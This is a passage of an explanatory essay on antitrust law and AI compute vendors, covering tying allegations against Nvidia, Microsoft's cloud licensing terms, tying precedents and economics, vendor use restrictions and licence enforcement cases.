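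The most specific allegation appears in 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a summary of the Reuters report published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers larger chip allocations if they also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors. Nvidia licensed the Groq technology in December 2025, in a deal that also let it hire the start-up's founder and several executives. The deal gave Nvidia a new product to sell alongside its chips. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department is separately examining whether Nvidia chose that form to avoid a merger review. The Reuters report shows that officials still thought the allocation allegation worth pursuing more than two years after rivals made it, but not that they had found such an offer. 鲍's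 summary also notes that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing.

Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026), a Dutch news agency story of November 12, reports that two government officials told the news site Semafor that Nvidia faced an antitrust investigation. It is unclear whether they meant a new inquiry or the existing one. At that point there was no sign that the Justice Department wanted to bring criminal charges. By early December 2026 the department had filed no public complaint about Nvidia's sales practices, so no American court has looked at the evidence.

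France is further along. Its competition authority searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023. Patton (2024), in *French competition authority confirms investigation into Nvidia*, reported that the authority's president, Benoît Cœuré, confirmed the investigation in July 2024 and told Reuters that the authority would charge the company "if the investigation is fruitful". In a general opinion on generative AI that summer, the authority had expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies. In July 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, reported that the inquiry was almost complete. Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end* explains that the investigators will either issue a statement of objections, to which Nvidia may reply before the authority's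 board rules, or close the case. Stan still listed the French case as open at the end of October. The authority has made no finding against the company.

Only China has announced a finding of this kind, and it is preliminary. When the Chinese regulator approved Nvidia's merger with Mellanox in 2020, it forbade Nvidia to bundle products or impose "unreasonable trading conditions" in China (Digital Watch, *China's market watchdog finds Nvidia violated antitrust law*). On September 15, 2025, the regulator announced that Nvidia had not complied with the merger conditions (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). It could fine Nvidia 1% to 5% of its sales in China in the previous year. The regulator did not say what Nvidia had done, so the announcement does not show that Nvidia tied networking products to its chips. The timing also gives reason to doubt the finding. Fortune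 (2025) reported that analysts saw the announcement as leverage in trade talks that American and Chinese officials were holding that week, and in November 2025 the White House announced that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies.

The 2020 conditions are better evidence than the 2025 accusation. Before Nvidia sold any Mellanox switches as its own, a regulator reviewing the merger thought that a company with both products might be tempted to tie them. This supports the critics' claims that the products are separate and that Nvidia had a motive to tie them, but it isn't evidence that Nvidia did so.

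### Microsoft's software on rival clouds

The condition that cloud customers complain about, by contrast, is in published licence terms, and the dispute is about its effect. In October 2019 Microsoft changed its rules so that customers who bought new licences for products such as Windows Server, its server operating system, could no longer use them on dedicated machines rented from Amazon, Google or Alibaba without buying additional rights. Customers who moved to Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, could get credit for licences they already held, but on the rival clouds they often had to pay for Windows again.

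Google complained to the European Commission in September 2024, alleging that Microsoft charged a 400% markup, or five times the Azure price, for running Windows Server on rival clouds. Microsoft's advertising had claimed that Amazon's cloud was five times as expensive as Azure for Windows Server and its SQL Server database. That figure is a best case for customers who already have the right licences, but the advertising makes it hard for Microsoft to deny that a price gap exists.

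CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers, complained about Microsoft in 2022. It settled in July 2024, when Microsoft agreed to pay it and to develop a version of Microsoft's software that members could offer their customers. Amazon, Google and Alibaba got nothing from the settlement. Google withdrew its complaint in November 2025, shortly after the Commission began to consider whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should come under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms. Neither complaint led to a ruling that Microsoft had broken European law.

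Britain's Competition and Markets Authority went further in July 2025, when its final decision on the cloud market found that Microsoft's licensing practices harmed competition by putting Amazon and Google at a disadvantage. It recommended an inquiry into whether Microsoft and Amazon should have "strategic market status", which would let the authority impose rules of conduct on them. Microsoft replied that the cloud market had never been so competitive. The authority reached its finding after a long inquiry with access to confidential prices, but it was investigating whether features of the market harmed competition, and it did not decide that Microsoft had broken the law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission opened a broad inquiry in late 2024 that, according to press reports, included Microsoft's cloud licensing. That inquiry is evidence only that officials took the complaints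 seriously.

Under American law, the tying product would be Windows Server and the tied product would be the rented machine. Digidyne is the nearest precedent, since Data General also used an operating system to sell its own computers, but Data General refused to license RDOS for other machines. Microsoft allows its software on rival clouds at a higher price, so its terms resemble IBM's surcharge on the government. A plaintiff would need to show that the extra charge left customers with no realistic choice, and that Microsoft has power over customers who could in principle move to Linux, which is free. Companies whose programs run only on Windows would supply the best evidence of that power, under the reasoning of Digidyne and Kodak.

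Section 3 of the Clayton Act would not help a plaintiff challenging the terms on a rented server, because it covers goods and a rented server is a service. The plaintiff would have to sue under the Sherman Act, which lacks Section 3's wording that a tie is unlawful where its effect "may be" to substantially lessen competition.

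## The case that a computing system may be sold as one product

Vendors reply to critics that a company ordering a cluster wants a machine that trains and runs models, and that the chips, the links between them and the software are parts of that machine. Nvidia has argued this more often than anyone, mainly through Jensen Huang, its chief executive until he resigned in November 2026. Huang also insisted that customers may buy the parts separately, which is a different defence and is in tension with the first.

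### Why Nvidia designs the parts together

Huang's technical argument appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. A large model no longer fits in one computer, so engineers divide it among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Faster chips do nothing to shorten the time spent on the exchange. Engineers call the consequence Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work runs *s* times as fast and the rest runs as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

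1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

In Huang's example computation is half the work, so even infinitely fast chips would only double the job's speed. If computation took 80% of the time and the network the other 20%, chips twice as fast would speed up the job 1.67 times, and no chip could speed it up more than five times. A company that releases faster chips every year therefore has good reason to improve the network as well.

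The other argument is financial. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 to $60 billion, including $15 to $17 billion for land, power and the building. That leaves at least $33 billion of equipment that earns nothing if the parts do not work together, and he said that nobody would take that risk without help. He added that suppliers who do not talk to each other over-design their parts to be safe, while a single team can trim those margins and get more output from the same power. NVIDIA (2026) claims that the result is "the lowest cost per token", where a token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes.

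The engineering argument is sound, but it shows only that the chips and the network must be designed to suit each other, not that one company must supply both. Nvidia and Mellanox did this as separate companies, and IBM used Nvidia's chips and a Mellanox network to build Summit, the fastest supercomputer of 2018. If Nvidia's network lowers the cost per token, most customers will choose it without being required to, as Stone told IBM about its cards. A requirement would protect quality only if customers could not tell a bad network from a good one, or blamed Nvidia for another company's faults.

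### Buying the parts separately

Nvidia does not claim a right to sell only whole systems. Huang said in 2024 that the company's philosophy was to build a whole data centre, then "disaggregate and sell to you parts" (Caulfield, *'Accelerate Everything,' NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX*). In 2025 he told Stratechery that Nvidia integrated its technology to work together but separated it so that other companies could work with it (*An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories*). When the same interviewer asked him in 2026 whether customers could pick and choose only if they ran on Nvidia chips, he said that they did not have to use all Nvidia chips or all Nvidia software.

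NVIDIA (2025) announced a practical step in this direction, NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies build partly custom systems around NVLink, the fast link between Nvidia's chips. Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches NVLink Fusion to connect any CPU with its GPU* mentions Fujitsu's and Qualcomm's processors as ones that could connect to Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the AI work. At the launch Huang joked that nothing gave him more joy than customers who bought everything from Nvidia, but that he was delighted when they bought anything. The offer makes Nvidia's system more open, but in the examples given the outside company supplied the general-purpose processor and Nvidia still supplied the GPU.

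Nvidia's answers to the tying allegations are more general. After the August 2024 complaints about cables and pricing, PYMNTS reported a spokesperson's statement that Nvidia made its products "openly available in every cloud" and to every business that wanted them on its own premises. The next month, in a statement printed by Fierce Electronics, the company cited its benchmark results as proof that it won on merit. In 2026 it gave a more specific assurance about its purchase of Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports that Nvidia's systems will not require customers to use the site, and that the site will keep working with other chip makers. Nvidia has made no comparably specific public statement about how it allocates scarce chips, which leaves open whether a customer who is free to buy a rival's switch would wait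 longer for GPUs after doing so.

If customers really can buy each part on equal terms, Nvidia has imposed no condition and wins. But a company that lists, prices and ships its switches separately will struggle to persuade a judge that switches and chips are one product. The one-product defence therefore matters most where a vendor refuses to sell the parts separately.

Nvidia's rack of 72 linked GPUs is the best candidate for a system that may be sold as one product. The GPUs' own connections work with Nvidia's switches, and a buyer could hardly ask for another maker's link between them. Outside the rack, customers have alternatives. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models on up to 16,000 Nvidia GPUs joined by other makers' Ethernet switches, and used Nvidia's InfiniBand for smaller models in the same family. That is strong evidence that the network between racks is a separate product.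 Under IBM's 1956 decree, a unit on its own base similarly counted as a separate machine, whatever cables joined it to its neighbour.

### Courts that accepted a combined product

Jerrold Electronics made equipment for community antenna systems, the forerunners of cable television. In the early 1950s it sold this equipment only as complete systems, with a compulsory service contract. In *United States v. Jerrold Electronics Corp.* (1960), Judge Van Dusen held that a system was not a single product. He cited three facts that are also true of most AI clusters: other companies sold the components separately, hardly any two systems had the same number of pieces, and Jerrold charged for each item instead of quoting one price.

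Van Dusen nevertheless excused the policy in its early years, because the equipment was delicate, the business was new, and a run of badly assembled systems could have ruined both Jerrold and the demand for cable television. The excuse stopped applying as the industry became established, and Jerrold lost on the later period because it failed to show that its reasons had lasted as long as the policy. The Supreme Court affirmed in 1961 without writing its own opinion.

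A vendor of a new kind of rack could make the same argument. Huang told Stratechery that the first racks of 72 linked GPUs had been "backbreaking work" and that Nvidia had "tortured everybody" with them, which sounds much like Jerrold's early experience. But the seller has to prove the difficulty and drop the condition when it passes. IBM could not have made this argument in 1935, because it had been leasing tabulators for thirty years.

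*United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (2001) offers vendors a defence with no time limit. Microsoft had built its web browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows, made PC manufacturers take both, and stopped them from removing the browser. The trial judge ruled this illegal under the per se rule. Seven judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case and unanimously set that ruling aside, sending the claim back for trial under the rule of reason.

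They gave two main reasons. The test of separate demand is based on how customers bought the products before anyone combined them, so the first company to make a useful combination may fail it. Companies with no monopoly also put browsers into their operating systems, which suggested that the combination had some value besides shutting out rivals.

The judges also explained why the card case did not settle the matter. IBM could have protected its machines by setting a quality standard for other makers' cards. Microsoft argued that other companies' programs could use the browser's code inside Windows, and the judges did not see how a quality standard for rival browsers could provide that benefit. This is probably a compute vendor's best legal argument, because it accepts the 1936 ruling and identifies a kind of product the ruling does not fit.

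The appeals court limited its holding on tying to platform software, on which other companies' programs run, and warned against extending it to every seller that claims tying is efficient. It also upheld the finding that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly, partly by mixing the browser's code with that of Windows and leaving the browser off the list of programs that users could remove. Microsoft had offered no good reason for either step. The government dropped the tying claim in September 2001, so no court weighed the harms and benefits of the tying.

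CUDA fits this description of platform software well. A switch fits it less well, though Nvidia would probably disagree. Huang told Stratechery that Nvidia had moved part of its computing software into Mellanox's network and that NVLink could not work at its present scale without this. If a switch does some of the arithmetic, rival switches built to a specification might not provide the same benefit. Meta's experience suggests that customers can do without that benefit between racks.

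The appeals court for the western states extended the Microsoft approach in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2023). Apple let developers distribute iPhone apps only through its App Store. It also required those who sold digital goods inside an app to use its payment system, and took a commission of up to 30% on those sales. The trial judge had found the store and the payment system to be one product. The appeals court disagreed because some developers wanted the store without the payment system, and concluded that Apple had imposed a tie.

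Apple still won, because the court declined to apply the per se rule. The court reasoned that software companies constantly bundle, unbundle and rebundle features, and that judges knew too little about the effects to condemn such ties outright. It applied the rule of reason instead, which requires the plaintiff to first show substantial harm to competition. The defendant must then show a benefit, and the plaintiff can respond by proving that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve it. Apple cited security and privacy as benefits, and Epic failed to prove that a workable alternative existed.

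A case against Nvidia could well come before the Ninth Circuit, which decided Epic. Nvidia is based in California, and Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department's San Francisco office was overseeing the inquiry. The Ninth Circuit also decided Digidyne, where it condemned outright a tie between an operating system and a processor. Epic concerned two services delivered through software, whereas a switch is a separate piece of hardware, so a judge could follow Digidyne on switches without contradicting Epic. Epic and Microsoft were both Sherman Act cases, but a plaintiff complaining about goods could add a claim under Section 3 of the Clayton Act.

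Smaller vendors have more to gain from the 2006 *Independent Ink* decision, which ended the presumption that a patent gives its owner market power. A subsidiary of Illinois Tool Works sold patented print heads and ink containers to printer makers, who promised to buy all their ink from it. The ink was unpatented, and Independent Ink made a chemically identical one. Justice Stevens, writing for all eight Justices who took part, observed that in 1988 Congress had required proof of market power for a related defence in patent suits, and that the Court's "strong disapproval of tying arrangements has substantially diminished" over the years.

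A start-up with patented AI chips and 2% of the market can therefore sell its chips only in complete systems, with little risk under the per se rule. The decision helps Nvidia far less, because a plaintiff can point to its market share.

### The single monopoly profit

The Court changed its attitude in large part because of an economic argument that Aaron Director and his colleagues at the University of Chicago developed in the 1950s. They doubted that a monopolist could earn a second monopoly profit by tying.

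Suppose that an office would pay at most $100 for a working tabulating system, and that the cards cost $10 to make. If card makers compete, the office buys its cards for $10 and IBM can charge $90 for the machine. If IBM ties the cards and charges $25 for them, the office will pay only $75 for the machine. With a card price of *p* and a machine that costs *m* to make, IBM's profit is

(100 − *p* − *m*) + (*p* − 10) = 90 − *m*.

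The card price cancels out, so if the machine costs $40 to make, IBM earns $50 with or without the tie. IBM should welcome a cheaper card maker. If a rival can make the cards for $8, the office can afford $92 for the machine, and IBM would lose $2 by insisting on its own cards. Economists who accept this reasoning infer that a seller who ties must have some other motive, such as protecting quality or charging heavy users more through the cards (metering). By the same reasoning, Nvidia gains nothing by forcing a network on its customers, since it can collect the whole sum through the price of its GPUs.

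Common ownership of the two parts can also make the system cheaper, as the French economist Augustin Cournot showed in 1838. Suppose that buyers will take 100 − *P* systems at a total price of *P* dollars, that the parts cost nothing to make, and that a different monopolist sells each part. Each monopolist ignores how its own price reduces the other's sales, so each charges $33.33, the system costs $66.67 and buyers take about 33 systems. A single owner would charge $50 and sell 50 systems, which leaves both the buyers and the seller better off. If Mellanox had real power over its type of network, this is a good argument for letting Nvidia buy it. It is a weaker argument for a tie, because an owner of both parts can charge the lower prices while selling them separately.

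### Where the arithmetic fails

The single-profit argument assumes that every office uses the same number of cards, that the cards have no use outside IBM's machines, and that IBM's hold on the machine market does not depend on who makes the cards. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions and found that tying can then be profitable.

Michael Whinston's 1990 article on tying and exclusion considers tied products that also have other buyers and are expensive to develop. Switches are an example. Suppose a rival must spend $100 million to design a new switch and expects to earn $80 million from customers with Nvidia clusters and $50 million from everyone else, for a profit of $30 million. If Nvidia's terms take away half of the first group, the rival's earnings fall to $90 million and it would lose money on the design. Companies that build clusters from AMD's chips then have fewer good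 networks to choose from, which makes AMD's chips less attractive. Nvidia gains on both chips and networks, and the $100 example includes neither gain.

Whinston found the overall effect of such ties uncertain and did not conclude that they always harm buyers. The strategy works best when the seller cannot easily reverse it, for example because it has built two products into one. The rival's size also matters. Broadcom, which sells switch chips to the largest cloud companies, could probably survive terms that would put a start-up out of business.

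Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman (2002) asked whether a tie could protect the monopoly over the machine itself. A newcomer might plan to sell better cards this year and its own machine next year, each costing $30 million to develop. If it expected to earn $25 million from cards this year and $45 million from complete systems next year, it would recover $70 million on an outlay of $60 million. If IBM tied its cards this year, the newcomer would lose the $25 million, fail to cover its costs and never start. IBM would give up a little profit this year, because its customers would miss the better cards, but it would keep its monopoly next year. Carlton and Waldman had Microsoft in mind, since a rival browser might have grown into a platform that made Windows unnecessary.

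They also showed that a tie can work this way when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Huang stressed this effect when he discussed CUDA on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said developers go where the users are, so Nvidia put CUDA on its consumer graphics cards "whether customers use it or not". This raised the cost of the cards by half when the company's gross margin was 35%. A $100 card that had cost Nvidia $65 would then have cost it $97.50, which fits his recollection that CUDA consumed all of the gross profit.

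That history shows how a bundle can create a valuable platform. It does not show a monopolist shutting out a newcomer, because Nvidia had no AI monopoly to protect at the time and bore the loss itself. But it makes the Carlton and Waldman theory more plausible for Nvidia today, since a newcomer now has to win developers as well as build a chip, and income from networks could help pay for both.

Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, went further in a 2009 article that rejected the single monopoly profit theory. He argued that a tie can take money from buyers even if no rival leaves the market. One of his mechanisms goes back to George Stigler's 1960s work on film distributors. Suppose a seller has market power over both chips and a software package. One customer would pay $90 for the chips and $20 for the software, and another would pay $75 and $35. If the seller offers the products separately,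 its best prices are $75 and $20, and it takes in $190 from the two customers. If it sells them only as a pair for $110, it takes in $220. The customers lose the $30 they would otherwise have saved and get the same products.

Elhauge defended the courts' strict rule, which condemns tying by a seller with market power unless the seller proves offsetting benefits. He made an exception for products that buyers use only together and in a fixed ratio. For those, he would require proof that the tie foreclosed a substantial share of the market. The 72 GPUs in a rack and the links between them come close to that exception, but the network between racks does not. For bundled discounts, he asked whether the price of the unbundled product had risen above what it would have been without the bundle. A vendor that raises the list price of its chips and then gives the increase back to customers who also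 buy its network would fail that test.

Erik and Herbert Hovenkamp replied in 2010 that sellers who use ties to charge customers different amounts often reach buyers whom a single price would exclude, so output may rise. This is a fair objection to a general rule against such ties, but it does not support the single-profit argument that the seller had nothing to gain from tying.

### IBM's software before and after 1969

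IBM's customers later tested whether people want a computing system as one product. Until the end of the 1960s, IBM supplied programs, training and engineers' help with its mainframe computers at no separate charge. In June 1969 it announced that it would price many of these separately, starting with 17 programs, and cut its equipment prices by 3%. The basic operating systems stayed free.

IBM's software bundle was less restrictive than the card clause because it did not forbid customers to use other companies' software. Independent sellers still had to compete with free programs. Applied Data Research, which sold a flowcharting program called Autoflow, faced a free IBM program for the same job and sued IBM in 1969. Independent software companies grew into a large industry over the next two decades, but that growth alone does not show that the bundle had been holding them back.

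Historians and participants disagree about why IBM made the change. Burton Grad and Watts Humphrey, who both worked on it at IBM, recalled fear of antitrust law as a leading motive. The dates fit, since IBM said in December 1968 that it would revise its pricing, and the government sued it for monopolization in January 1969 after a long investigation. Others point out that the System/360 operating system had cost IBM far more than planned and that free support grew more expensive with every new customer.

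Franklin Fisher, IBM's chief economic witness in the government's case, gave a third explanation in a 1983 book with two co-authors. He argued that early customers wanted the bundle because they did not know how to run a computer, and that IBM dropped it once they had learned. Fisher had been defending IBM, but few people doubt that the early customers were inexperienced. His explanation resembles Van Dusen's reasoning in Jerrold, which also implies that the justification is temporary.

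It is also unclear how much unbundling helped independent software companies. Martin Campbell-Kelly's 2003 history of the industry describes successful products that came before it. Autoflow went on sale in 1965, and Informatics began selling Mark IV, a file-management program, for $30,000 in 1967. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a large family of compatible machines, so a software company could write one program for thousands of potential customers. The market would probably have grown without unbundling, but more slowly, because customers had to get used to paying for software.

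Independent companies did well in databases and file management during the 1970s, but few tried to sell a replacement for the operating systems that IBM still gave away. This suggests that the zero price mattered, although the evidence is weak because an operating system is also harder to write and riskier for a customer to replace.

IBM's mainframes kept working, and IBM kept dominating the business, after customers could choose their programs separately. This suggests that the parts did not have to be sold as one product. Many customers saw the 3% cut in equipment prices as a disguised price rise, since they now had to pay for help that used to be free. By the single-profit argument, equipment prices should have fallen by as much as customers had to spend on what IBM no longer included. If those customers were right, IBM was able to charge them more in total, probably because they had already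 written their own programs for its machines and could not easily leave.

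## The case that vendors may restrict how their compute is used

Many of the conditions that vendors attach to compute restrict how customers use it without requiring them to buy a second product. Cloud providers forbid customers to send spam or attack other people's computers, and Nvidia forbids buyers of its gaming cards to run the cards' software in data centres. Defenders of such terms argue that a tie does harm by moving purchases from a rival to the seller, which a use condition does not do. A company that stops sending spam buys nothing more from its cloud provider, and no rival of the provider loses a sale. IBM's leases also confined each machine to a stated place and kind of work, and the government did not challenge that clause.

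But a seller can phrase almost any purchase condition as a use condition. IBM could have licensed its tabulators only for processing IBM cards, which would have been a condition on use but would have excluded the same card makers. Anyone who defends use conditions therefore needs a way to recognize the ones that are really purchase conditions.

### Petrol pumps, amplifiers and television sets

The oldest precedent on the vendors' side is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Sinclair Refining Company* (1923). Sinclair supplied petrol dealers with an underground tank and a pump for a nominal sum, one dollar in its standard contract, and the dealers agreed to use them only for Sinclair's petrol. A dealer who put another brand through the pump lost the right to the equipment. The Commission had ordered thirty or more refiners to stop this practice. Its lawyers pointed out that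 most dealers outside the larger cities would not bother with a second pump, so they sold only one brand.

Justice McReynolds, writing for the Court, was not persuaded, because nothing in the contract stopped a dealer from selling other brands. Manufacturers would sell a pump to anybody for $300 to $500, and a dealer could buy Sinclair's petrol with or without its pump. He also thought that a refiner had a fair interest in assuring motorists that petrol sold under its brand was genuine.

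*Sinclair* is a weaker precedent for use conditions than it looks. The clause was in substance a purchase condition, because it restricted whose petrol went into the pump, although the company described it as a limit on the pump's use. It survived because the dealer could easily get another pump. McReynolds contrasted this with an earlier case about shoe machinery, in which a manufacturer that broke the lease risked losing machines it might not be able to do without. For a company training large models, Nvidia's chips are much more like the shoe machinery than the pump.

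In *General Talking Pictures Corp. v. Western Electric Co.* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a restriction on what equipment could be used for. The American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) owned patents on vacuum-tube amplifiers, which worked equally well in home radios and cinema sound systems. Its subsidiaries had exclusive rights in the cinema business, and about fifty other manufacturers were licensed to make amplifiers for home and amateur radio only. One of them, the American Transformer Company, sold amplifiers to General Talking Pictures for use in cinemas. Both companies knew that the licence did not allow the sale, and they ignored the notices on the amplifiers.

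Justice Butler held that patent owners may limit a licence to one field of use, and that seller and buyer had both infringed. After a rehearing, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the same result in November 1938. Justice Brandeis reasoned that making and selling amplifiers outside the licence was the same as making and selling them without one. He left open what the result would be if an ordinary customer bought an amplifier made for home use and then installed it in a cinema. Justice Black dissented both times. He wrote that General Talking Pictures owned the amplifiers, and that a patent owner should not control what people do with ordinary equipment they own when so much of the country's machinery is patented.

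The decision helps a vendor that treats customers differently according to how they use its product. It also shows that a use condition can shut out a rival, because General Talking Pictures competed with AT&T's subsidiaries in cinema equipment and could no longer use the amplifiers it had bought. The Court accepted that exclusion because the patents covered the amplifiers themselves, and AT&T could have refused to license anyone. Brandeis left open whether a patent owner can still restrict a product after an authorized sale, which is the subject of patent exhaustion.

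Courts now judge most limits on where, how or for whom a customer may use a product under the rule of reason, because of the U.S. Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Continental T. V., Inc. v. GTE Sylvania Inc.* In the early 1960s Sylvania, which made only 1 to 2% of the television sets sold in the United States, cut its number of dealers and required each to sell Sylvania sets only from an approved shop. Continental, a San Francisco dealer, fell out with Sylvania over a new dealer a mile away, began moving sets to an unapproved shop in Sacramento, and lost its franchise. A jury awarded Continental $591,505, which the judge trebled as the antitrust laws require. The judge had told the jurors to follow a 1967 precedent about Schwinn bicycles, which made any limit on where a dealer resold goods it had bought unlawful in itself.

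The Court overruled the Schwinn precedent. Justice Powell explained that such a limit reduces competition among dealers in one brand but may help that brand compete with others, for instance by giving dealers a reason to invest in repairs and promotion. He concluded that judges should look for a "demonstrable economic effect" and avoid "formalistic line drawing".

This rule favours vendors, but it does not permit every restriction. Powell noted that Sylvania's dealers could sell competing sets, and that competition between brands protects buyers when one maker restricts its dealers. Sylvania had about 2% of the market when it adopted its plan, while RCA had as much as 70%. Nvidia's position resembles RCA's, so competition between brands protects its buyers less than it protected Sylvania's.

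### What vendors forbid today

Nvidia's best-known restriction on use applies to its drivers, the programs that let an operating system control a graphics card. Under the driver licence issued on February 25, 2025, software for its GeForce and Titan consumer cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". Customers may install it only on cards they own and may not use it to offer commercial hosting. If they break any of the terms, the licence ends automatically without notice, and they must destroy their copies.

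The data-centre clause dates from late 2017. It originally exempted blockchain processing, the calculations behind cryptocurrencies, but the 2025 text does not. Neither version defines a data centre. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on a forum run by the GPU company Lambda, suggested that a small rack of servers in an office, used as remote workstations, could not reasonably count as one.

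A second licence covers the toolkit that programmers use to write CUDA software. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), last updated on January 26, lets programmers use the toolkit to "develop applications only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". It also bars them from decompiling or disassembling the toolkit's output "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform".

The output is the compiled program. Translation layers such as ZLUDA convert the instructions in a program compiled for Nvidia's chips into ones that another company's chip can execute, so the customer does not need the source code or a new version. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that the clause is in the licence file installed with CUDA 11.6 and later releases, but not with 11.4 or 11.5. The clause seemed to be aimed at ZLUDA, in which Intel and AMD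 had both taken part, and at some Chinese chip makers. Developers who have the source code can still rewrite it for AMD's chips under the clause, though this is slower and costs more than translation.

The large cloud providers' acceptable use policies are different in kind, because they don't restrict whose chips, software or network equipment the customer uses. Amazon's July 2021 policy prohibits illegal or fraudulent activity, violations of other people's rights, incitement to violence or terrorism, child abuse material, attacks on computers and networks, and unsolicited mass email. Google's and Microsoft's policies cover much of the same ground. Microsoft (2025) also requires customers who use its AI services to maintain human oversight and access controls, and prohibits any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations".

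### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Cloud providers routinely suspend small customers and seldom explain why, but in 2025 Microsoft acted against part of a national army and publicly explained its reasons.

Microsoft supplied Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. After press reports that the military was using them to target civilians in Gaza, the company conducted a review and hired an outside firm to help. On May 15, 2025, it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds run by other providers.

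On August 6 the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review with the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the agency's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

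Smith said that Microsoft had not opened the customer's files. The reviewers had read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages, which showed that the ministry used AI services and how much storage it used in the Netherlands. These records supported parts of the Guardian's story, but they could hardly have shown that the files were intercepted phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. The first review had missed the problem, and the second began only because journalists had found it.

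The suspension may not have ended the surveillance. The Guardian, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's questions. If the sources were right, Microsoft's condition sent business to its largest competitor, whereas IBM's card clause kept business with IBM.

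### How the terms bind

Microsoft did not need a court order, because a cloud customer's programs run on the provider's machines. The provider can enforce its terms by switching off access, and a customer who objects has to sue. Parler, a social network, sued Amazon for suspending its service in January 2021 over violent posts, claiming that Amazon had broken the contract and conspired with Twitter. Judge Rothstein, in the federal court in Seattle, refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found that the contract allowed immediate suspension for a breach and that Parler had almost no evidence of a conspiracy.

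A software licensor has less direct control once the program is on the customer's own computer. It can sue for breach of contract, but it usually recovers only the loss it can prove, and only from someone who accepted the contract. A copyright claim is much stronger because a court can award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, even without proof of loss, and can hold liable a company that helped others to infringe. Licensors therefore like to argue that a customer who breaks the licence also infringes the copyright.

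The Ninth Circuit limited that argument in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft. InfoLawGroup's *Ninth Circuit Highlights the Importance of Well-Drafted Software Licenses* (2010) reports that Blizzard changed its terms to ban such programs and introduced software to detect them. MDY then altered Glider to avoid detection and warned its customers that using it broke Blizzard's terms.

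Blizzard argued that every player who used Glider was copying the game into the computer's memory without a valid licence. The judges agreed that players held a licence and did not own their copies, but they distinguished two kinds of licence term. Conditions limit the scope of the licence, and a customer who goes beyond them may infringe copyright. Covenants are other promises, and breaking one is only a breach of contract. Even a breach of a condition infringes only if it involves an act that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement by making the licence depend on avoiding it. They held that the ban on bots was a covenant. MDY still lost part of the case, because Glider evaded Blizzard's detection software in breach of a separate statute, and the court sent back for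 trial the claim that MDY had interfered with Blizzard's contracts.

This ruling affects Nvidia's two clauses differently. Nvidia wrote the data-centre clause as a limit on the licence itself, and installing a driver on a server copies the driver, so a company that installs GeForce drivers in a data centre may infringe Nvidia's copyright. The translation clause concerns the toolkit's output, and under the same licence developers own the applications they write. It is hard to see which of Nvidia's copyrights a translator would infringe, apart from those in any Nvidia library code inside the applications. Someone who wrote a translation layer without accepting the licence would not have broken a contract either, though Nvidia might claim, as Blizzard did, that the person had induced others to break their contracts.

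In *Apple Inc. v. Psystar Corp.* (2011), the Ninth Circuit allowed a company to limit its software to its own hardware. Psystar, a small computer maker, bought retail copies of Apple's Mac OS X and sold them with its own machines, although Apple's licence permitted the software only on an "Apple-labeled" computer. Picker (2011) explains that software companies call such transactions licences because the buyer of a copyrighted work may normally resell the copy, whereas a licensee may not.

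Psystar first brought an antitrust claim, which failed in the trial court. Sunstein Law's *Apple Strikes Back Against the Clones* reports that the judge refused to apply the Kodak ruling on lock-in because Apple disclosed its restriction before the sale and customers who disliked it could buy another computer. Psystar then accused Apple of copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use a copyright to control something it does not cover. It relied on *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999), in which another appeals court found misuse in a licence that restricted a telephone switch's operating system to the manufacturer's own equipment.

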